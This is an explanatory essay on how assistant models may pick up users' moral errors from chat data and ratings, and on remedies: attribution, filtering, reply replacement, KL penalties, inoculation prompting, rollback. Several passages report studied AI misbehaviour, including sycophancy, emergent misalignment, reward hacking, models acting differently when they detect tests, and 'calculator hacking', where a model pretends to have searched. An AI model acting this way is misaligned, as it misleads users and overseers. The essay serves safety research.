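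They then tried the method on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a widely used collection of conversations, and the filter removed 244 of them. The table shows how many percentage points training added to the rate of bad answers, averaged over 15 failure modes:

| Model | Nothing removed | 244 flagged examples removed | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
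| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models a little, but GPT-4.1 did better when the researchers removed examples at random. They have no tested explanation for this. Except for the smallest model, the improvements are too small to matter much in practice.

The benefit was also unclear in open conversation. The researchers used Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one AI talks to the model being tested and another scores the transcript. After 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, they couldn't distinguish the filtered version from the unfiltered one.

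*Alignment Forecasting* calls UltraChat real data in the sense that developers train models on it. But language models wrote both sides of its conversations, so it contained no user mistakes for the filter to find.

### Tracing a habit back to its examples

Once a model has a bad habit, data attribution can estimate which training examples caused it. The researcher first turns the habit into a number, such as the probability the model assigns to a set of unfair letters. They then calculate how that number would change if each weight moved slightly, and which way training on each example moves the weights. An example gets a high score if it moves the weights in a direction that would strengthen the habit.

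Paulo and colleagues give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_m

Here ∇φ lists how much the habit φ changes with each weight, and ∇ℓ_m lists how much the error on example m changes with each weight. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights to reduce the error. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the error on the other examples, so a single example has less effect.

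Suppose a model has only two weights, and ignore H. Raising the first weight by one unit strengthens the habit by 2, and raising the second by one unit weakens it by 1. The manager's chat raises the first weight by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1, so its influence is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7. A chat in which the assistant kept objecting lowers the first weight by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1, so its influence is −0.5. A chat about a tax form might raise the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, which gives an influence of 0.

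Real models have billions of weights, so researchers can't calculate H exactly. They approximate it, or leave it out and check whether the two lists point in similar directions.

In either case, the score only predicts what would happen without the example. It can also be high for superficial reasons. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the top-ranked examples mostly shared words with the answer under investigation. Testing the prediction requires removing the suspected examples, training the model again and checking whether the habit weakens. A second model should be trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because without that comparison the GPT-4.1 result above could have looked like a success.

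### What happened when researchers retrained

Paulo and colleagues ran this test on the seven-billion-parameter model they had trained on wrong career advice. They tried different ways of removing a fifth of the 5,900 examples and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the starting weights and the order of the data.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
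| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores clearly measured something real, but removing the 1,180 examples that seemed most responsible still left the model badly misaligned, because it learned much the same fault from the rest. If thousands of users have had help shifting blame, removing the worst few hundred chats from the training data may not achieve much either.

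The researchers couldn't say what made an example influential. Advice that was clearly wrong and overconfident tended to score higher for influence, but the relationship was only moderate. A filter that ranked examples by harmfulness was less useful, since removing the 20% of examples it ranked most harmful hardly changed the model.

Scores also transferred poorly between models. When the researchers trained the same model twice with different seeds, the two rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering one model's data with another model's scores still worked to some extent, but generally less well. A company that had traced a bad behavior in last year's model would probably have to repeat the work for this year's.

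Kowal and colleagues tried to make the scores depend less on wording. They started from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, rather than from one bad answer, and asked which examples strengthened it. They tested this on four datasets in which half the examples were normal and half flawed. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced the trait after retraining, and their method did this better than ordinary influence scores. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model far more "evil" than training on everything.

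Both methods took almost 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare H. At that speed, a million chats would take nearly two weeks. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the trait took 57 seconds, or about 16 hours for a million chats. It did well when the training data resembled the trait but sometimes failed completely on a dataset of faulty maths solutions. The manager's letter doesn't look evil either, so this kind of shortcut might miss it.

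### Attribution on more realistic data

Neither study used chats from a commercial assistant. Paulo's experiments used wrong advice that a model had written for research. Kowal and colleagues included one set of human conversations, the English part of the OpenAssistant collection, which people had written to train open assistants. About 2–3% of the full collection is toxic.

Training a base model on all of the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of that reduction may come from training on much less data. The result is still useful, because a small amount of bad text in ordinary human writing had a measurable effect and the method reduced it.

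Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, investigated a fault that nobody had deliberately planted in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They gave the same prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M to the versions from before and after preference training, and grouped the changes in the replies with the training examples that pushed the model toward those changes. Most groups involved harmless changes, such as putting titles in bold, but in one group the later version complied with harmful requests that the earlier one had refused.

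Harmless formatting instructions, such as a 50-word limit, led the seven-billion-parameter model to comply with 7.6% of the harmful requests they were attached to, although the earlier version almost never complied. In the highest-ranked training examples, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected reply refused.

Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and the rate fell to 2.9%. Removing 30,000 random pairs left the rate at 6.7%. When they kept the suspected pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected replies, the rate fell to 1.7%, although the model also got somewhat worse at maths.

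The manager's thumbs-up could create this kind of pair, with the letter preferred over the objection. Here, though, twenty language models wrote the replies and GPT-4o graded them, so no user's approval was involved. An investigator who found the same fault in a commercial model could therefore be wrong to blame its users.

Outsiders can't run this test on ChatGPT or Claude, because it requires the training data and a version of the model from before the stage in question. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model that came with both.

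### Comparing model versions

Someone without access to the training data can still compare how two versions of a model behave. The simplest way is to give both the same moral cases, such as the Reddit conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, and see whether the newer version excuses the person who wrote the post more often.

Such cases can look like tests, though, and a model may behave differently if it detects one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

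The OpenAI researchers instead used real conversations as test cases. They cut off a stored chat after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. For the manager's chat, they could stop just after he insists that his colleague should have caught the problem. If the old version gave in at that point and the new one gives in more readily across many such chats, the model has changed.

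The researchers applied this simulation to four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The simulation predicted the right direction of change in 84% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

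Its estimates of the exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of the 20 categories had estimates that were more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same. The worst estimate, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

Outsiders without access to private data could do something similar with public chats, but the predictions are weak. When the researchers used 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

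The ChatGPT conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so some of the same chats could end up in training. A company measuring what a model had learned from chats would have to keep the test chats out of the training set.

### Audits and live conversations

A fixed set of cases can only find the failures it covers. In a behavioural audit, the auditor can also follow up on a suspicious reply or keep insisting, as the manager did. How long the auditor insists may matter. In the Petri audits of GPT-4.1, forecast-based filtering had the lowest score for concerning behaviour when audits ran for up to 30 turns, but had no such advantage at 10.

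An automated audit can also look for new kinds of misbehaviour in simulated or live chats. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that their audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and rarer faults are harder to catch. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

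After release, a company can run its graders on live conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically and published only overall rates. Sharma and colleagues also used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations. Ratings alone would be a poor substitute for this analysis, since the sycophantic GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's A/B test.

However, a change in the live rate doesn't necessarily come from the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Users' requests change, and so do the company's standing instructions to the model. For example, more managers may want help with harsh letters before annual appraisals. Giving both versions the same requests avoids this problem.

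A grader that reads the manager's live chat also can't check who made the mistake. For this kind of error, invented cases with known facts may be more informative than even a very large number of real ones.

### The with-and-without test

None of these methods proves that a model learned an error from its users. Successive versions of a model differ in far more than their user data, and an error successfully traced to training data may have come from a paid rater or another model.

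The most direct proof would come from a provider giving two copies of a model the same further training, except that one copy would train on users' chats and ratings and the other on an equal amount of other material. The other material should be similar to the chats in topic and length, because differences in length alone misled Rao and colleagues about how models recover from misalignment.

This comparison would show the effect of user data as a whole. To isolate the effect of the moral errors, the provider would need a third model, trained on the same chats with the bad examples corrected. In the manager's case, the provider could mark the objection as the preferred reply instead of the letter. If the first model behaves worse than the third, the errors are responsible, not just the style or subject matter of users' chats.

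The test cases should resemble the manager's chat without copying anything in the training data. Each could have two versions that differ only in whether the manager or his colleague made the mistake. Suppose the model trained with the errors writes 46% of the unfair letters and the model trained on corrected data writes 38%, while both write 90% of the fair ones. That would suggest the errors carried over. If the first model also wrote more of the fair letters, it might just have become more willing to write letters.

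These numbers are invented, but an eight-point gap is smaller than the nine-point difference Fraser and colleagues saw between random seeds. The provider would therefore have to repeat each training run several times, which is expensive. It would also have to publish the result even if it was embarrassing.

It is unclear whether any provider has published a full with-and-without test for moral errors in a commercial assistant. Meta came fairly close when it compared BlenderBot 3x with the previous version, but it had also trained on paid crowdworkers' judgements, and it measured the general quality and safety of replies rather than moral errors specifically. OpenAI published no such comparison for the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Providers have the data and models to run a full test, so some may have done so privately.

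Academic researchers could run a smaller test by training an open model on WildChat, as Zhao and colleagues did for WildLlama, then training it again after correcting the replies that help users wrong someone. This test would use real users' mistakes, though it wouldn't show what happened inside ChatGPT.

### Rival explanations

Without such a test, a model that writes unfair letters could have learned to do so in several other ways. Each suggests a different comparison:

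| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Test the model just before the stage that uses chats |
| Paid raters or automated judges | Train with their ratings but without users' ratings |
| Example replies written by other models | Replace those replies and keep the users' chats |
| A general weakening of refusals | Train on an equal amount of harmless data |
| A change in memory or standing instructions | Test both versions with the same instructions and no memory |

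Pretraining is a plausible source of sycophancy, because a model can represent sycophancy long before anyone rates its replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted a direction for sycophancy from a model trained on only 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of its eventual total. Adding this direction to the internal activity of another model, Apertus 8B, made its replies measurably more sycophantic. The result doesn't show how much pretraining contributes to sycophancy in a finished assistant.

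Paid raters' influence is harder to separate from users' influence because the two groups can share the same preferences. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers, for example, shared users' preference for agreeable replies on contested moral claims.

Several causes can also act together. A model may learn from pretraining to side with whoever is speaking, and users' ratings may then strengthen that habit. A habit present before any fine-tuning could still have come partly from users if the pretraining text included chats people published online.

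## How carry-over is limited

A company can try to stop the manager's mistake from spreading before it trains on his chat, during training, or after the new model is finished. The hard part is recognising that the letter is unfair, and most of the remedies work only if someone has already done so.

### Removing risky chats

The simplest remedy is to leave bad chats out of the training data. Toxicity filters would miss the manager's chat, but a developer can also filter out examples that make a model more compliant, whatever their subject. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, built a filter like this because even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals. They found that a fine-tuned Llama 3 could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more willing to comply with both.

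The filter starts from 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. The researchers subtract the model's average internal activity on the refusals from its average activity on the compliant answers. The result is a direction, v, that represents compliance. Each training example then gets a score:

risk = (activity on the stored reply − activity on the model's own reply) · v

The dot product measures only the part of the difference that lies along v. To save computing time, the researchers estimate the second term from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. The manager's letter should score high if the model in training would have refused to write it.

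They took 10,000 examples each from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to a set of harmful requests:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Trained on everything | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
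| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, but only Llama 3 on Alpaca came close to its original rate. The researchers didn't test removing 2,000 examples at random. However, an older filter that removed the same number lowered the rate for Llama 3 on Dolly only from 79.0% to 74.3%, so the choice of examples matters.

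These datasets contain ordinary questions, not users' wrongdoing, and the test requests were openly harmful. The riskiest examples also tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, so a company that filtered its chats this way might throw out many honest letters along with the manager's.

### What deletion throws away

Suppose 1,000 users ask for a letter blaming someone else, and the assistant writes it for 600 of them and objects to the other 400. If the developer deletes every chat with a bad request, it loses the 400 objections along with the 600 letters. The model then learns nothing from these chats about how to handle such requests, so its existing behavior stays the same. If the developer deletes only the chats with bad replies, the 400 objections remain. If the developer instead replaces the 600 letters with better replies, it has 1,000 good examples.

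In WildChat, classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic but only 6.58% of replies. Even if every toxic reply followed a toxic message, more than a third of the toxic messages must have received a non-toxic reply. A filter based only on user messages would delete all of those non-toxic replies.

Deletion also discards a lot of useful training material when a reply is good in one way and bad in another. The manager's letter is well written but unfair, and a developer may want the model to learn the writing. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which 95% of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. Models trained only on the clean 5% learned much less of the wanted trait. Training longer on those examples helped but badly damaged the quality of the replies.

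### Replacing the reply

In the *Optimus* experiments, keeping a toxic message and giving it a bland reply that thanked the user for talking worked much better than deleting it. But a model that learns to give bland replies isn't very useful, so Cheruvu and colleagues also had a safety-trained Llama 2 model write a considerate reply to fit each conversation. They then added DPO, with the new reply as preferred and the toxic reply as rejected.

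These are the rates of toxic replies for the Llama 2 chatbot in the version with less obvious wrongs, such as agreeing with a toxic remark. The columns show which tool flagged the examples:

| Treatment of flagged examples | Llama 2 | OpenAI Moderation | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 44.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Reply replaced with a fitting one | 7.6% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
| Reply replaced, then DPO | 3.2% | 9.7% | 7.7% |

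The rate was 59.6% without treatment and 13.1% after training on harmless conversations only. With DPO, even the weaker detection tools brought it below 13.1%, probably because the model learned a general preference from the flagged pairs and applied it to examples the tools had missed.

This had a limit. When the researchers made the detector miss 85% of replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the most common kind in the dataset, the chatbot still gave toxic replies 46% of the time. If a tool recognises hardly any unfair letters, a developer has few pairs to learn from.

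Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated Weeks and colleagues' attacks, using automated agents against a small chatbot that learns from its users. Without a defence, 54.8% of the chatbot's replies to toxic messages were toxic. An earlier filter reduced this to 18.1%, and *Optimus* reduced it to 0.6%. This is encouraging for companies that want to keep training models on conversations with users, although the chatbot was old and the agents' attacks were unsophisticated.

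For the manager's chat, the best replacement might be a letter that honestly explains the mistake, since he does need to explain it to someone. But whoever writes the replacement has to notice the problem first.

### Written principles and a cap on ratings

Developers can also keep the chats unchanged and change how they score replies. Grading against written principles helps because the grader, unlike the user, has no personal stake in the reply. But it didn't prevent the April 2025 update to GPT-4o from being sycophantic. Before the update, OpenAI already scored replies for consistency with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

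Capping the weight of users' ratings would make the principles count for more. If both scores in the earlier formula run from 0 to 1 and the company caps approval's weight at 0.1, higher approval can offset a shortfall of at most about 0.11 in the principles score. A letter that scores 0.2 lower on principles than a candid reply would therefore lose, however much users like it. The company would have to check the cap whenever it added a signal, because a signal such as repeat visits could also reflect users' approval and push its total weight above 0.1.

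But a cap protects only against wrongs the grader can detect. It also has a drawback, since users often know better than any grader whether a reply answered their question.

### Reliable users and unclear reactions

Another option is to give more weight to users whose ratings have proved reliable. Suppose a company has checked some of each user's ratings against careful reviewers, and a user agreed with them in a fraction a of cases. If users make their mistakes independently, the best weight is:

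weight = log( a / (1 − a) )

A user who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets 0. So one very reliable user slightly outweighs five mediocre ones who disagree.

Weighting each user's ratings would help against careless or hostile raters. It wouldn't help much with the manager, who may rate recipes and spreadsheets well and rate badly only when he has something to hide. It also fails if many users share his weakness, because their mistakes are then not independent. To calculate the weights, a company needs a history for each user. Anthropic separates rated chats from account IDs, which is good for privacy but would make such a history harder to build.

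Ignoring unclear reactions is easier. A developer can discard a polite goodbye unless the user has also said whether the reply worked. In the experiment with nightly training, this rule helped at first but didn't screen out sincere thanks for failed work. The manager's thumbs-up is clear, so the rule would keep it.

### The KL penalty

Developers can also limit how far any reward moves the model. They commonly use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from those of a reference copy:

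KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

The sum covers all possible replies y. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL

The best balance between the two terms multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one.

Suppose the reference model writes the manager's letter 20% of the time and objects 80% of the time, and that a badly chosen reward gives the letter 1 and the objection 0:

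| β | Probability of the letter after training | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |

A strong penalty almost cancels the effect of the bad reward. But it would weaken the effect of a good reward just as much, so if the reference model already wrote the letter 93% of the time, the penalty would help preserve that behavior. Cheruvu and colleagues found this trade-off with DPO, where β plays the same role. Lowering β reduced toxic replies further, but it also made the chatbot worse at predicting ordinary ones.

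The choice of reference matters too. If a company uses its latest model as the reference for each update, a β of 1 raises the probability of the letter from 20% to 40% in the first update, then to 65%, 83% and 93% in the next three. Four cautious updates therefore change the model as much as one far less cautious update would. A fixed reference prevents this build-up, much as restarting from the original model did in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*.

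*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys related ways to keep a model from losing old abilities as it learns new ones. Some methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and others mix old training examples into the new data. A developer could use either to protect a model's habit of objecting to unfair requests. Mixing in old examples requires storing them, which raises privacy concerns if they are users' chats.

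### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit carry-over. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose, roughly, that a model has little to learn from a reply it already expected. For example, if the model gives the letter's first word a probability of 0.2, its error on that word is about 1.6. If the developer adds "Take the user's side, even if this is unfair to others" and the probability rises to 0.8, the error falls to about 0.2, and training changes the weights much less.

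Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code. A similar instruction might therefore stop the manager's letter from corrupting a model's wider behaviour, while leaving the model just as likely to write such letters.

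Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to suppress the narrow fault itself. In one test, on sycophancy, they trained a small Gemma model on maths problems in which the user's proposed solution was always correct and the assistant praised the user and agreed. The model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction far less effective.

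In another test, they trained a model on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five instructions they tried made the model's replies less harassing than a baseline that only added a safety instruction after training. Stronger wording such as "very mean and disrespectful" worked better than milder wording. Instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases.

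Inoculation requires the developer to know the fault in advance, and early tests suggested that its protection may weaken with longer training. It also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. That is a serious problem here, because the manager asks for an unfair letter and the developer wants the model not to give in to such requests. An instruction to put the user's wishes above fairness might still work, since the model could learn to give in only when that instruction is present, but none of these experiments tested this.

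Other results also make the method look less dependable. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of tests that used the training format. Most inoculated models did so in 1% of cases or fewer, but they did so almost every time when the inoculation instruction was present, and sometimes after an instruction that meant the opposite. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task), and that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the benefit to having any fixed instruction in training. The wording must also matter, because Tan and colleagues got no benefit from a very similar instruction that didn't mention the fault.

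*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a more favourable result for inoculation. Inoculated models that had learned reward hacking scored about as well on tests of broader misalignment as models that had never learned it. As an alternative to inoculation, the researchers trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to express that belief, even when challenged, but this training did not protect it from broader misalignment as inoculation had.

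Dymkiewicz and colleagues adapt inoculation for data with few clean examples. They add the inoculation instruction only to the mixed examples. They give the clean examples, which are 5% of the data, a variety of ordinary instructions, and repeat these examples until they make up a quarter of the training data. In all six of their tests, including one on sycophancy, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with standard inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait.

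With the improved method, treating a clean example as bad did little harm, but treating a bad one as clean caused the unwanted trait to return. A company sorting millions of chats could therefore inoculate any it was unsure about and treat as clean only a small set that careful reviewers had approved.

### Safety training afterwards

A company can also train on its users' chats first and correct the model afterwards, which works fairly well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good replies. Afterwards, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned even when the prompt resembled its old coding tasks, far less than when they mixed the good and bad examples.

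The correction has to cover the same subject as the mistake, though. Ten thousand polite answers about travel and cooking might do little to change how a model treats absent colleagues. Safety examples usually concern obviously dangerous requests, so a company would have to deliberately write or collect cases like the manager's.

### Launch tests, staged release and rollback

If a fault remains after training, a company can still decide not to release the model. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a release.

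After the problems in April, OpenAI promised to treat bad model behaviour, such as deception or personality problems, as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user metrics looked good. This addresses what went wrong, but OpenAI didn't say how much sycophancy would be too much, so outsiders can't tell how strict the rule is.

It also said it would sometimes add an early test phase for users who volunteer. A staged release limits how many people a bad model reaches, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But people who volunteer to try a new assistant may not resemble the people who ask it for help with a quarrel. Volunteers also report only what they notice, and people affected by the advice, like the junior colleague, aren't in the test group to report what the volunteers miss.

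As the GPT-4o rollback showed, a company that keeps its old model can undo a bad update quickly. But a rollback doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, and the company still has several days of chats and ratings from the faulty model. If it later trains on them, the new model can relearn some of the withdrawn behavior, so it would make sense to exclude chats from that period or replace the faulty model's replies.

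### Separation, deletion and unlearning

Keeping business chats out of training protects customers' secrets, but those customers are still exposed to carry-over from consumers' chats. A law firm that uses the same model as a teenager gets whatever the model learned from those chats. Only a separate model for businesses, trained without consumers' chats, would prevent this.

Opting out or deleting a chat doesn't undo earlier training. The sure way to remove what a model learned from the manager's letter is to retrain it without the chat, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

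Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result with less computation, for example by adjusting the weights so that the model is worse at reproducing chosen examples. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature. Most involve a trade-off among practicality, complete removal, and resistance to attempts to recover the material. Researchers still have no established way to guarantee that a model has forgotten something.

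Moral habits are hard to unlearn. A company that wants to remove a person's address from a model can identify exactly what to remove, but a habit of blaming absent colleagues may come from thousands of chats, so forgetting the manager's chat would make almost no difference. The model also has to keep some related knowledge, because it can't object to an unfair letter if it can't recognize one.

### When one model teaches another

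Developers often train a model on replies that another model wrote, so a fault can reach a company that never had the original chats. If a developer trains a model on thousands of letters from an assistant that has learned to shift blame, the new model can learn the same habit. Deleting the manager's chat at the first company wouldn't affect the second company's model.

Filtering the replies may not stop carry-over. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs don't visibly express it. Tan and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that inoculation can also block subliminal learning.

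How far a fault spreads can also depend on who wrote the replies a model is trained on. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, using an inoculation instruction. When later tested with that instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had written the wrong trivia answers itself, and about 22% if another model, Qwen3, had written them. However, training on its own answers didn't clearly help Qwen3.

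Replacing bad replies can spread faults in the same way, because a model usually writes the replacements. When Cheruvu and colleagues attacked the model that wrote their replacements, about 11% of the attacks produced a toxic "correction". A developer therefore has to check the replacements as carefully as the original replies.

### Who sets the standard

A provider that removes moral errors from its training data has to decide what counts as a moral error. Leaving the data alone also sets a standard, because the model then learns from whatever the users who gave feedback approved of.

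This is the best argument for a written, public standard. Such a standard can protect people outside the conversation, and outsiders can check the model's behavior against it. When GPT-4o began to flatter people, OpenAI had to admit that its Model Spec discouraged this. A company can change private instructions to reviewers without anyone noticing. Publishing the rules lets people argue with them and ask the company to change them.

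The objection is that the company still writes rules for hundreds of millions of people who may disagree with them, and as the slavery example showed, the people who write the standard can be the ones who are wrong. A user who puts loyalty to family above fairness to strangers can read the document but can't vote on it. Filtering out chats that express an unpopular moral view could also make the disagreement harder to see. The company's next model may then represent that view poorly, and users who hold it may get increasingly dismissive answers.

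The objection is much stronger against a rule about eating meat, or about when to break an unjust law, than against a rule that excludes the manager's letter. Few people of any moral outlook approve of blaming someone for a mistake they didn't make, so excluding the letter imposes very little on anyone. A provider could therefore filter out a short list of wrongs done to other people and leave contested questions to its users. Someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a harsh but honest appraisal might be included or left out.

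The written standard may also differ from the one the company enforces. In the *Optimus* experiments, OpenAI's Moderation tool caught 84% of replies that expressed a prejudice but only 37% of those that overlooked signs that a person was at risk. Perspective caught 51% and 20%, respectively. The same published principles could lead to quite different training data depending on the tool used, so a company would also need to publish its filters' error rates.
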